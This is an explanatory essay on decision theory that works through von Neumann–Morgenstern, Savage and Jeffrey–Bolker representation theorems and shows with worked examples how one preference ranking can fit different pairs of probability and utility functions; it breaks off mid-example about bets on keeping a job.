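# The non-uniqueness of beliefs and desires in decision theory

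## How beliefs and desires are read off preferences

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices fit together. According to its orthodox version, expected utility theory, a rational agent prefers the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by how probable she thinks it is. Her beliefs are represented by a probability function, which gives every event a number between 0 and 1 for how confident she is that it will happen. Her desires are represented by a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how much she wants it.

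Most people first learn decision theory as a way to get from beliefs and desires to choices. Since Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, theorists have also used it in reverse, to infer an agent's beliefs and desires from her preferences. They have proved that this is always possible if her preferences are orderly enough. But usually more than one set of beliefs and desires fits the same preferences, and some of these sets differ on which events she thinks likely.

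The starting point is a preference ranking, which orders options from worse to better, with ties allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* begins with two conditions on this ranking. It is complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or ranks them equally. It is transitive if, whenever she likes B at least as well as A and C at least as well as B, she likes C at least as well as A. Completeness is demanding because it is not obvious that anyone needs a settled view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty. Transitivity has a more practical defence, which is that someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C would pay to trade A for B, B for C and C for A, and would end up with A again and less money.

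### Measuring a desire, then a belief

A person's ranking of outcomes she is sure to get doesn't show how strongly she prefers one to another. If she chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit her choices, and so do 100, 0 and −8. The example comes from Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, which traces the worry to the ordinalists of the early twentieth century, including Vilfredo Pareto, who held that there is nothing more to utility than order. If they had been right, expected utility would be an empty notion, because averages depend on more than order. For example, an even gamble between outcomes with utilities 2 and 4 has a higher average than one between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5, 3 against 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but gives the second gamble the higher average, 5 against 3.

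Ramsey got around this by asking about gambles as well as sure things. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a traveller prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1. Both numbers are free choices, like marking the freezing and boiling points of water as 0 and 100 on a thermometer. We then offer her either Bangkok for sure or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she is indifferent. If that happens when Cardiff's chance is 3/4, the lottery's expected utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4, so Bangkok's utility is 3/4 too. With a small change, the method also works for prizes outside the original range. If she is indifferent between Cardiff for sure and an even chance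 of Kyoto or Amsterdam, Kyoto must have utility 2, since half of 2 is 1.

The procedure assumes that the traveller weighs lotteries by their expected utility, which seems to be the very thing the ordinalists denied. Schwarz replies that measuring any hidden quantity requires some assumption about how it relates to what we can observe. The expected-utility assumption can also fail. An agent might rank Bangkok between the other two and yet prefer it to every lottery between them, however good the odds, in which case the method yields no number.

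Once we know the traveller's utilities, we can use them to measure a belief. We replace the stated odds with an event she has to judge for herself, such as whether she will pass an exam next month. Suppose a ticket pays the Cardiff holiday if she passes and the Amsterdam one if she fails, and she values it exactly as highly as Bangkok, which has utility 3/4. If *p* is her probability of passing, then *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 3/4, so *p* = 3/4.

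That calculation assumes that Cardiff is worth the same to her whether she passes or fails the exam. It uses 1 as Cardiff's value, which was measured before the exam was mentioned. The simplest bet requires the same kind of assumption. Suppose she can choose between a prize if a coin lands heads and the same prize if it lands tails. Unless the prize is equally desirable to her either way, her choice of heads doesn't show that she thinks heads is more likely. The assumption is safe for a coin but less so for an exam, because a holiday may be better when there is something to celebrate.

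Suppose she gives herself only a 3/8 chance of passing, but Cardiff is worth 2 to her if she passes and 0.4 if she fails. Bangkok's worth varies in the same proportion, and Amsterdam is still worth 0. The ticket is worth 3/8 × 2 = 3/4, as before. Cardiff for sure is worth 3/8 × 2 + 5/8 × 0.4 = 1, also as before, and the same calculation gives 3/4 for Bangkok. She therefore makes all the same choices, even though she now expects to fail. A utility function is called state-dependent if, like this one, it allows the same prize to be worth different amounts depending on how the world turns out.

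Ramsey anticipated what Richard Bradley, in *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem*, describes as the problem of the simultaneous determination of belief and desire. Choices depend on both, so the contribution of each has to be separated. Ramsey began with propositions he called ethically neutral, whose truth or falsity does not in itself matter to the agent. Let *p* be one of these, and suppose the agent prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y*. If she is indifferent between "*x* if *p*, *y* otherwise" and "*y* if *p*, *x* otherwise", her probability for *p* must be 1/2, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* explains. The expected utilities of the two gambles differ by (2P − 1) × (*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)), where P is the probability of *p*, and since she prefers *x* to *y*, this difference is zero only when P = 1/2. Such a proposition can serve as a fair coin without anyone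 having to state the odds. Ramsey also had to identify the neutral propositions from her preferences, so his method depends on whether neutrality can be inferred from preferences.

### Existence and uniqueness

A representation theorem is a proof that any preference ranking obeying certain axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility. It therefore covers a whole class of agents, whereas offering lotteries one at a time measures only one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used four axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if an agent ranks A below B and B below C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. The stubborn lover of Bangkok violates this axiom. Independence requires that if an agent likes B at least as well as A, she still does when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third option.

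The existence part of their theorem guarantees that at least one utility function reproduces the agent's ranking. The uniqueness part guarantees that any two such functions differ at most in their zero and their unit. Existence alone allows a theorist to describe the agent with numbers, but leaves open how much of the description reflects the agent and how much reflects the theorist's choice of numbers. Uniqueness helps separate the two, because a feature shared by all the functions that reproduce her ranking may be a fact about her, while her ranking cannot have revealed any feature on which they differ.

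Changing the zero and unit of a utility scale is a positive affine transformation, which multiplies every utility by a positive number and then adds a constant. If Amsterdam and Cardiff are assigned 1 and 5 instead of 0 and 1, the rule is *u*′ = 4*u* + 1, and Bangkok's utility changes from 0.75 to 4. Because the chances in any lottery sum to one, every lottery's expected utility changes by the same rule, so the best lottery remains the best. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Temperatures of 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so "twice as hot" means nothing on these scales, but comparisons between gaps stay the same. Likewise, Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on both utility scales.

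Utilities derived from preferences don't fix an absolute level of desire, so they can't be used to compare how strongly different people want something. Two travellers may share every preference even though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives. This limit is compatible with each of them having a definite goal. Probabilities can also be rescaled harmlessly. Edward Elliott's draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives the example of multiplying every probability by 10 while keeping the utilities fixed. Every expected utility becomes ten times as large, but the ranking doesn't change, and neither does any judgement about which event is likelier and by what ratio.

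Harmful non-uniqueness involves more than the choice of zero and unit for utility. A pair consists of one probability function and one utility function, and two pairs are equivalent if they reproduce exactly the same preference ranking. The exam example has two equivalent pairs. On the first, the traveller thinks a pass is more likely than a fail, by 3/4 to 1/4, and Cardiff is worth the same to her either way. On the second, she thinks a fail is more likely, by 5/8 to 3/8, and Cardiff is worth five times as much to her after a pass as after a fail. No change of zero or unit turns one pair into the other.

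### What the agent ranks

How much this problem affects a theory depends on what the agent ranks in it. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, she ranks lotteries with given probabilities. Her own beliefs about the world play no role, so there is no risk of misidentifying them, but few real decisions come with given probabilities. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit may have good weather records, but she still has to judge how far they apply to that day.

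Leonard Savage's theory of 1954 starts from states, the ways the world may be, and prizes, the things the agent may receive. The agent ranks acts, which are rules that assign a prize to each state. For example, going for a stroll without an umbrella assigns a miserable wet walk to rain and a very comfortable one to dry weather. An act's expected utility is the sum, over all states, of the state's probability times the utility of the prize the act yields in that state. Savage proved that an agent who satisfies his axioms has exactly one probability function and a utility function unique up to a positive affine transformation. This result goes much further than von Neumann and Morgenstern's because it derives the probabilities from the agent's preferences instead of assuming them in the lotteries.

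The result requires a very large set of acts, one for every possible assignment of prizes to states, including an act that yields a miserable wet walk whether or not it rains. It also requires treating each prize as worth the same in every state, an assumption that the exam example gave reason to doubt.

Richard Jeffrey dropped the division between states, prizes and acts. In his theory, the agent ranks propositions, placing one above another if she would rather learn that it is true. An act is a proposition she can make true. Jeffrey calls the worth of a proposition its desirability, which is its expected utility given that it is true. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the theory's axioms and representation theorem in the 1960s.

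Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains the idea with the example of a swim among friends, in which the swimmer may or may not get cramp. If, for example, swimming without cramp has desirability 10, swimming with cramp has desirability −20, and the chance of cramp given a swim is 1/10, then the swim has desirability 9/10 × 10 + 1/10 × (−20) = 7. The −20 is itself an average, because someone who gets cramp may or may not drown. In Bolker's version this subdivision never stops, so no proposition has a desirability that is independent of the agent's beliefs.

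Broome also credits Jeffrey's theory with avoiding the artificial gambles of the older theories. In those theories, the theorist attaches outcomes to events at will, and may ask the agent to imagine that a coin toss settles tomorrow's weather. Jeffrey's agent keeps her actual beliefs about what causes what, and ranks only propositions she considers possible. But the artificial gambles let theorists vary the odds while holding the prizes fixed, and without them Bolker's theorem gives much weaker uniqueness than Savage's. Unless an agent's preferences are unbounded, they can fit pairs of probability and utility functions that differ by a fractional linear transformation, a wider class of changes than the affine ones, and such pairs can differ over which of two propositions is more likely.

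### The claim under test

People commonly suppose that there is a determinate fact about what an agent wants, and how much more it wants one thing than another, which could stay the same while its beliefs about the world changed. Elliott attributes a sharper version of this view to realists about belief. They hold that degrees of belief and utilities are independent factors that together determine preferences, and that any admissible probability function could in principle go with any admissible utility function. Constructivists instead take preferences as basic and treat probabilities as a convenient way of describing the pattern in them.

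The existence part of a representation theorem cannot settle whether the standard pair of probability and utility functions represents the agent's real beliefs and desires. Even under Savage's theorem, the same preferences can be described by some rule other than expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* defends the standard pair by inference to the best explanation. That is a respectable form of argument, but it requires one explanation to be better than its rivals. When two equivalent pairs both use expected utility but differ over what the agent believes and wants, the preference ranking alone gives no reason to favour either.

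The difficulty arises even for an agent whose preferences are in order. Real people have gaps in their rankings and break the axioms, but those are separate reasons to doubt that their goals are precise. The traveller can compare any two of the options on offer, and her preferences among them satisfy the axioms. She could also answer every question about which holiday she would take on which terms, and both accounts of her exam would fit all her answers.

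## Why Jeffrey's theory leaves probabilities open

The two accounts of the traveller's exam differed in how much a holiday was worth to her in different states. Jeffrey's theory has no prizes whose worth could vary by state, but one preference ranking can still fit several pairs of probability and desirability functions. Bolker's uniqueness theorem gives the exact form of all these pairs, so we can calculate how much the probabilities can vary and which facts about them the ranking determines.

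### The averaging rule and Bolker's axioms

Jeffrey set out his theory in *The Logic of Decision*, first published in 1965. It has one rule for desirability. If two propositions A and B cannot both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities:

des(A or B) = [P(A)·des(A) + P(B)·des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The swim among friends was an example, with weights of 9/10 and 1/10. Dividing P(A) and P(B) by their sum gives the probability of each given that "A or B" is true. We need these probabilities to work out how welcome the news of "A or B" would be.

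A tautology, such as "it will rain or it won't", is true whatever happens, so learning it is not news. Its desirability is the average over everything the agent thinks possible. We can set this average at 0, as we did with Amsterdam's utility, so that good news has positive desirability and bad news has negative desirability. Contradictions are not ranked, since nobody could learn that one was true.

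The mathematics behind the theory comes from Bolker's *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966). Jeffrey's desirability is a quotient of this kind, because it is one quantity (probability times desirability) divided by another (probability), and both add up over incompatible propositions. Bolker's *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967) then stated the result for Jeffrey's theory. His axioms are stated only in terms of the agent's preferences, without numbers. They require the preference ranking to be complete, transitive and continuous. Continuity roughly means that if a sequence of propositions closes in on a limit, their places in the ranking close in on the limit's place.

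The averaging axiom is the preference counterpart of Jeffrey's rule. When A and B are incompatible, an agent who prefers A to B must rank "A or B" strictly between them, and an agent who ranks A and B equally must rank "A or B" level with both. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory*, an online essay defending Jeffrey's framework, gives the example of someone who would rather visit the Museum of Jurassic Technology than the Getty Museum. She should rank visiting one or the other below visiting the first and above visiting the second.

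As Broome points out, this axiom is much weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which covers mixtures of two options in any proportion the theorist chooses. In a disjunction, the propositions' own probabilities determine the proportions. But the axiom rules out probabilities of zero. If B had probability zero, "A or B" would be exactly as desirable as A, whereas the axiom requires it to fall strictly between A and B. Bolker answers that we can leave propositions with zero probability out of the ranking.

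Impartiality is harder to grasp. Suppose the next person to phone will be Ann, Ben or Cleo. The agent would be equally pleased to hear from Ann or Ben, and much more pleased to hear from Cleo. If she thinks Ben is more likely to call than Ann, the news that the caller is Ben or Cleo is worse than the news that it is Ann or Cleo, because it leaves a smaller chance that the caller is Cleo. For example, suppose Ann and Ben each have desirability 2 and Cleo has desirability 8, and their probabilities of calling are 0.1 for Ann, 0.2 for Ben and 0.1 for Cleo. Then "Ann or Cleo" has desirability 5, and "Ben or Cleo" has desirability 4. She would rank the two disjunctions equally only if Ann and Ben were equally likely to call.

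This gives us a test of whether two equally desirable propositions are equally probable. The impartiality axiom requires the test to have the same result whichever third proposition we use in Cleo's place, provided its desirability differs from theirs. Broome is uneasy about the axiom because the only explanation of why the test works is that desirabilities average according to probability, which the axioms were supposed to establish. He thinks Savage's corresponding axiom has the same problem. In a talk with the same title as Jeffrey's book, *The Logic of Decision*, Bolker (1998) called impartiality a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". Like Ramsey's ethically neutral proposition, it gives the theorist a standard for equal probability.

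The remaining conditions concern the domain, the set of propositions to be ranked. The domain must contain the negation of each of its propositions and the disjunction of any set of them, even an infinite set. It must also be atomless, meaning that every proposition can be divided further, as the swim could. No real person has considered so many propositions, so the assumption is an idealization about how finely she could divide the possibilities. Bolker's existence theorem shows that, for any ranking on such a domain that obeys the axioms, at least one pair of a probability function and a desirability function reproduces the ranking and satisfies Jeffrey's rule.

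### How one ranking fits many pairs

Suppose we have found one such pair, P and des. In its general form, the uniqueness theorem lets us replace each desirability *d* by (a·*d* + b)/(c·*d* + e), a fractional linear transformation, as long as we adjust the probabilities to match. The formula simplifies if every pair gives the tautology desirability 0 and, as always, probability 1, because b must then be 0 and e must be 1. The equivalent pairs are exactly those of the form

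P′(X) = P(X) × (1 + c·des(X))

des′(X) = a·des(X) / (1 + c·des(X))

where a is positive and 1 + c·des(X) is positive for every proposition X in the ranking. When c is 0, the probabilities stay the same and a only changes the unit of desirability. Any other value of c changes the probabilities.

Choosing a unit as well as a zero does not remove this freedom. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, states the theorem with a equal to 1 + c, so a proposition whose desirability is 1 keeps that desirability. This fixes both the zero and the unit, but c can still vary.

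To see that the new functions form a proper pair, note first that P(X)·des(X) adds up over incompatible propositions, by Jeffrey's rule. P′(X) equals P(X) + c·P(X)·des(X), so it adds up too. It is always positive, and it gives the tautology probability 1. The new product P′(X)·des′(X) is just a·P(X)·des(X), so the new desirabilities obey the averaging rule with the new probabilities. The ranking also survives. For any two propositions X and Y,

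des′(X) − des′(Y) = a·(des(X) − des(Y)) / [(1 + c·des(X)) × (1 + c·des(Y))]

Since a and both factors in the denominator are positive, the left side has the same sign as des(X) − des(Y). The new desirabilities therefore rank X and Y in the same order as before, and preserve any tie between them.

For example, suppose someone gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and a desirability of −1, and gives dry weather a probability of 0.4 and a desirability of 1.5. The average desirability is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1.5 = 0, as it should be for a tautology. With c = 0.5 and a = 1, the factor for rain is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so its probability becomes 0.3 and its desirability −2. The factor for dry weather is 1 + 0.75 = 1.75, so its probability becomes 0.7 and its desirability about 0.857. The average desirability is still 0.

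On the original pair she expects rain and mildly dislikes it, while on the new pair she expects a dry day and dislikes rain twice as much. Her ranking is the same on both, with dry weather above the tautology and the tautology above rain.

The example's domain is too small for Bolker's theorem, because it contains only three propositions that could be true and doesn't divide rain or dry weather any further. We can use the same numbers in a large enough domain by borrowing a construction from Broome. The possibilities are the points on a line from 0 to 1, and each proposition is a set of points, ignoring differences of zero length. Rain occupies the first 0.6 of the line, and every part of it has desirability −1. Dry weather occupies the rest, and every part of it has desirability 1.5. This domain has no smallest propositions, and the same transformation makes a dry day more likely than a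 rainy one.

### What the ranking settles about probability

The formula for P′ also shows which facts about probability every equivalent pair shares. If a proposition is ranked level with the tautology, so that learning it was true would be neither good nor bad news, its desirability is 0. The factor 1 + c·des(X) is then 1 for every c, so the proposition's probability never changes. The preference ranking therefore determines an exact probability for any such proposition.

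If X and Y both have desirability *d*, the transformation multiplies both of their probabilities by 1 + c·*d*, so the ratio between their probabilities stays the same, even if X and Y aren't neutral. If the agent is twice as confident of X as of Y on one pair, she is twice as confident on all of them. The test with the phone callers works because it compares only the probabilities of propositions that she finds equally good.

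Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, prove similar results for a theory that brings prizes back into Jeffrey's setting. In their example, Eve has sent a paper to a journal that may reject it, ask for a revision or accept it. She cares only about which of these happens, so further details, such as which editor handled an accepted paper, don't affect how desirable acceptance is. The probabilities she gives those details, given acceptance, are therefore the same on every equivalent pair. Only the probabilities of rejection, revision and acceptance themselves can differ.

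Their numerical example fits Eve's case. Suppose the three outcomes each have probability 1/3, with utilities of 0 for rejection, 1/2 for revision and 1 for acceptance. An equivalent pair gives rejection probability 1/6, revision 1/3 and acceptance 1/2, with utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1. For example, on both pairs a revision is worth exactly as much as the news that the journal has made a final decision, so that the paper is either accepted or rejected. Each is worth 1/2 on the original pair and (1/2 × 1 + 1/6 × 0) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4 on the new one. Revision keeps its probability of 1/3 because Eve ranks it level with the tautology.

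Samet and Schmeidler call the second probability function more optimistic because it makes better outcomes more likely relative to worse ones. They call the second utility function more content because less of the total gain comes from moving to the best outcome. Moving from revision to acceptance accounts for half of the total gain on the first pair but only a quarter on the second. They prove that equivalent pairs can always be ordered from least to most optimistic, and that the more optimistic pairs are also more content, which offsets the optimism. In Jeffrey's notation, a positive c makes the agent more optimistic and a negative c makes her less so.

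The ranking can also determine which of two propositions is more likely when they are not equally desirable. Suppose A, B and C are mutually exclusive, and the agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather learn "B or C" than "A or C". She must then think B is more likely than A. If A were at least as likely as B, "A or C" would be better news, because it would offer a better alternative to C and at least as large a chance of avoiding C. For example, let A have probability 0.1 and desirability 6.5, B have 0.5 and 1.5, and C have 0.4 and −3.5. Then "A or C" has desirability −1.5 and "B or C" about −0.72. Making A as likely as B would reverse the order of these disjunctions, so no permitted value of c can do it, since none changes the ranking.

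### How far the probabilities can move

How much freedom the agent's ranking leaves depends on how good and how bad its propositions get. The number 1 + c·des(X) has to be positive for every X. If the best proposition has desirability *s* and the worst has desirability −*t*, c must be greater than −1/*s* and less than 1/*t*. (If desirabilities only approach these limits without reaching them, c can also equal −1/*s* or 1/*t*.)

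In the weather example, every part of the rainy stretch is worth −1 and every part of the dry stretch is worth 1.5, so c can take any value between −2/3 and 1. The probability of rain is 0.6 × (1 − c), so her ranking, which puts a dry day above a rainy one, is compatible with any probability of rain between 0 and 1.

A wider range of desirabilities leaves less room for the probabilities to vary. Suppose rain and dry weather still average −1 and 1.5, but each now divides into better and worse cases, the best worth 10 and the worst −10. Then c has to lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and the probability of rain between 0.54 and 0.66. Rain is therefore more likely than dry weather on every equivalent pair. Dry weather could be more likely only if c were greater than 1/6, and a single proposition with a desirability of −6 or lower is enough to rule that out.

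Even so, the probabilities of the best and worst cases remain as undetermined as before. With c between −0.1 and 0.1, the probability of the proposition worth 10 can be almost 0 or almost double its original value. If the extremes were 1,000 and −1,000 instead, c would have to lie between −0.001 and 0.001, but the probability of the best proposition could still be almost 0 or almost double. Larger stakes therefore narrow the range of probabilities she could assign to ordinary events, but not to the extreme ones.

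The freedom disappears only if desirability has no limit in either direction. Suppose there is no upper limit and c = −0.001. A proposition with desirability 1,000 would then get probability zero, and anything better would get a negative probability. Every other negative value of c fails in the same way at some level of desirability. If there is also no lower limit, sufficiently bad propositions rule out every positive value. That leaves c = 0, so the probability function is unique and, if the tautology's desirability is fixed at zero, only the unit of the desirability function can change.

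Probabilities remain open if desirability is unbounded in only one direction. If it has no upper limit but has a lower limit of −*t*, c can be any number from 0 up to 1/*t*. As Broome explains, we can then transform the desirabilities so that they have an upper limit as well. With c = 0.5 and a = 1, for instance, a desirability of 100 becomes about 1.96, and larger ones approach 2 without reaching it. We can also turn some functions with an upper limit into functions without one, provided that no proposition reaches the limit. The lack of an upper limit may therefore depend on which of the equivalent pairs we chose, so it needn't mean that the agent finds anything extremely desirable. But if desirability is unbounded in both directions on one pair, it is unbounded in both directions on every equivalent pair.

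### Whether anyone has unbounded desires

Joyce thinks there are compelling reasons why nobody should have preferences that are unbounded in both directions, and he expects non-uniqueness to be the normal case in Jeffrey's theory. One such reason he gives is the St Petersburg paradox. In one version, a gamble gives a prize of utility 2 with probability 1/2, utility 4 with probability 1/4, utility 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each prize adds 1 to the gamble's expected utility, which is therefore infinite. The gamble would then be better than any of the prizes it offers, and an expected utility theory cannot accommodate it.

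Broome notes that the St Petersburg gamble is one of the artificial gambles that Jeffrey's theory does without, so the probabilities have to be the agent's own. Suppose she considers an endless series of incompatible propositions with desirabilities 2, 4, 8 and so on, and gives them probabilities 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on. Their total probability is 1/3, and the sum of probability times desirability is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or 1. Dividing this sum by the total probability gives their disjunction a desirability of 3, although there is no limit to how good its parts are. The paradox therefore shows that the agent's probabilities would have to fall fast enough, as the propositions became better or worse, to keep every such sum finite, but not that unbounded desirability is inconsistent in Jeffrey's theory.

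That makes unbounded desirability possible, but we still need a reason to think that anyone has it. Broome complains that neither Bolker nor Jeffrey made clear what unbounded preferences would be like. An agent who had them would have no best or worst proposition, but the same may be true of an agent with bounded desirabilities. Jeffrey did give an exact condition for unboundedness, but Broome finds it intuitively opaque. Broome needed to assume that everyone in a society has unbounded preferences to prove a version of John Harsanyi's theorem, on which social utility is the sum of individual utilities. He thought this assumption was "asking for a large coincidence".

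*Subjective naturalism in decision theory* counts austerity among the advantages of Jeffrey's framework, meaning that an agent's ranking contains only propositions she herself thinks possible. This makes it harder to defend, as a general rule, the assumption that desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, which a unique probability requires. Theorists who value austerity can't add ever better and worse propositions to her ranking just to get a unique probability, because she must already consider them possible.

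An observer could not discover from any finite number of comparisons that an agent's preferences were unbounded. The propositions in those comparisons have a highest and a lowest desirability, so some values of c other than 0 will fit them all. The observer would have to assume that the pattern continues forever. It would also be strange if someone's probability for rain tomorrow were settled only by her attitudes to endlessly better and worse possibilities that she thinks almost certain not to happen. Unbounded desirability seems to be a special case that the theory permits, and there is little reason to expect it of people in general. Getting a unique probability without assuming this requires adding to the theory. Joyce adds a separate ranking of propositions by confidence, and Bradley adds conditional propositions.

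### Propositions as arrows

The equivalent pairs are easier to picture if we draw each proposition as an arrow from the origin of a graph. The arrow for X ends at the point (P(X), P(X)·des(X)). In the original weather example, the arrow for rain ends at (0.6, −0.6) and the arrow for dry weather ends at (0.4, 0.6). We find the arrow for a disjunction of incompatible propositions by placing their arrows end to end. Combining the arrows for rain and dry weather gives the arrow for the tautology, which ends at (1, 0).

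Desirability is the vertical coordinate divided by the horizontal one, so it is the slope of the arrow. The agent prefers propositions with steeper upward arrows, whatever their length. With a = 1, moving to an equivalent pair keeps every arrow's height the same but slides its tip sideways by c times that height. When c = 0.5, dry weather moves right from 0.4 to 0.7 and rain moves left from 0.6 to 0.3, which changes the slopes but not their order.

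This picture shows the facts about probability that every pair shares. An arrow that lies along the horizontal axis has no height, so it doesn't move. Two arrows that point in the same direction still do so after the slide, and the ratio of their lengths doesn't change. The picture also shows the limits on c. Every arrow must stay to the right of the vertical axis, because probabilities have to be positive. If some arrows point almost straight up and others almost straight down, they can slide only a little either way. If there are arrows arbitrarily close to vertical in both directions, any slide would push one of them across the axis.

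Bolker had this geometry in the 1960s, in a more abstract form. He had first studied averaging in the hope of proving theorems relevant to quantum mechanics, as Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, recalls. His version concerns measures, functions that give each proposition a number and add up over incompatible propositions. Probability is a measure, and so is probability times desirability, which can be negative. For any number *x*, we can form a further measure by taking *x* times the probability and subtracting probability times desirability:

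J(*x*, X) = *x*·P(X) − P(X)·des(X)

This equals 0 exactly when des(X) = *x*, so a family of such measures, one for each *x*, contains the agent's whole ranking.

Bolker proved that the averaging axiom, with some continuity assumptions, guarantees a family of measures whose zeros give the ranking in this way, but the measures need not take the simple form above. He also showed that impartiality holds if and only if the measures span a two-dimensional space, so that each is a combination of the same two. Those two can be probability and probability times desirability. Without impartiality, we might be unable to describe the agent with one probability function and one desirability function under Jeffrey's rule.

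The plane also determines how unique the pair is. Any measure in it that is positive for every proposition can serve as the probability function, once we rescale it to assign 1 to the tautology. There is only one probability function if the positive measures all lie along a single ray from the origin, but there are many if they fill a wedge, and the pairs then differ by fractional linear transformations. In his talk, Bolker called the second case "weird (J/B) uniqueness", after Jeffrey and himself. According to Samet and Schmeidler, Jeffrey said the logician Kurt Gödel had suggested to him the linear structure of the set of equivalent pairs.

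In 2009 Vladimir Nesov reached a similar idea by a different route. He rescaled utilities so that they were all positive and probability times utility summed to 1 over all the possibilities. The product then has the form of a second probability function, and the expected utility of an event is its value under the second function divided by its value under the first. Nesov observed that one can mix the two functions in different proportions without changing the ranking of events, as long as the new first function contains a larger share of the old first function than the new second one does. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of rational agents, saw that this was clearer with each event drawn as a vector, and his colleague Abram Demski published an account of it. Demski credited Jeffrey and Bolker with the original discovery and called the change of description a Jeffrey–Bolker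 rotation.

The name comes from turning all the arrows around the origin by the same angle. This keeps their directions in the same order, so it preserves the ranking as long as every arrow stays to the right of the vertical axis. It usually also moves the tautology away from (1, 0). Resetting the tautology's probability to 1 and its desirability to 0 then leaves a sideways slide and perhaps a change of unit, just as in Bolker's theorem.

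### Two paths and two worlds

Demski illustrated the rotation with an agent who must choose between a left path and a right path without knowing which of two worlds she is in. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to badlands full of bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. She gives each combination of path and world a probability of 0.25, so she assigns probabilities to her own choice as well as to the worlds. The city is worth 1, the badlands −1, the village 0.5 and the swamp −0.5.

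These values average 0, so we can apply the normalized formula directly. With c = 0.5 and a = 1, the numbers change as follows.

| Path and world | Original probability | Original desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Right path, Left World | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| Left path, Right World | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.67 |
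| Right path, Right World | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |

With the original numbers, going left has a desirability of 0.25 and going right has a desirability of −0.25, so she prefers to go left. With the new numbers, going left has a probability of 0.375 + 0.1875 = 0.5625 and a desirability of about 0.22. Going right has a probability of 0.4375 and a desirability of about −0.29, so she still prefers to go left.

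The probability of Left World is 0.5 on both pairs. It has to stay the same because she ranks Left World level with the tautology, at an average desirability of 0. On the original pair, the probability of being in Left World is 0.5 whichever path she takes. On the new pair, it is 0.375/0.5625, or about 0.67, if she goes left, and 0.125/0.4375, or about 0.29, if she goes right, so her choice of path is now evidence about which world she is in. An act and a state can therefore be independent on one pair and dependent on another, even though both pairs fit the same ranking.

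Whether going left is evidence for Left World or for Right World depends on the sign of c. With c = −0.5, the two figures swap and going left becomes evidence for Right World, as in Demski's own version, which used a rotation of 30 degrees. Since the desirabilities run from −1 to 1, c can be anything between −1 and 1. Across that range, the chance of Left World given that she goes left varies from almost 0 to almost 0.8, but she always prefers the left path.

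## Why Savage's axioms leave probabilities open

Bolker's theorem gives an agent a unique probability function only if her desires have no limit in either direction. Savage's theorem needs no such assumption, and textbooks usually credit it with showing that anyone who satisfies his axioms has exactly one probability function. Statisticians and game theorists often start from a person's probabilities without saying where they come from. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) describes the received view that Savage's theorem grounds these probabilities in the person's observable choices. But the theorem has a hidden premise that each prize is worth the same in every state. Without it, the same choices fit almost any probability function.

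### From bets to probabilities

Savage starts with bets that pay a better prize if an event happens and a worse one if it doesn't. If an agent would rather bet on rain than on a train strike, with the same two prizes, Savage concludes that she thinks rain is more likely. With enough of these comparisons, he can rank all the events by how likely she thinks they are.

To turn the agent's order of events into numbers, Savage assumes that she can divide the states into events as small as we like. Suppose she divides them into a hundred small events and doesn't mind which of the hundred she bets on. If she would rather bet on rain than on 59 of them together, but would rather bet on 61 of them together than on rain, her probability for rain is between 0.59 and 0.61. Finer divisions narrow this range to a single number.

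The last step is to define the utilities. *Context-Dependent Utilities* (Gaifman and Liu 2015) gives a simple version that needs only two fixed prizes, with utilities 1 and 0. To measure an act that the agent ranks between them, we look for an event such that she is indifferent between the act and a bet that gives her the better prize if the event happens and the worse one if it doesn't. The utility of the act is then the probability of that event. We measured the traveller's desire for Bangkok in a similar way, except that the odds now come from the agent's own bets.

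Savage's conclusion about rain and the strike assumes that the prizes are worth the same in either event. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.6 to keeping her job next year (A) and 0.4 to losing it (B). She can win a small sum of money or a larger one. Counting only what the money adds to her life, the two sums are worth 1 and 2 to her if she keeps her job, but 2 and 4 if she loses it, because she would need the money more.

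We now offer her a choice between a bet on A and a bet on B. Either bet pays the larger sum if she wins and the smaller sum if she loses.

- The bet on A has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.0.
- The bet on B has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2.

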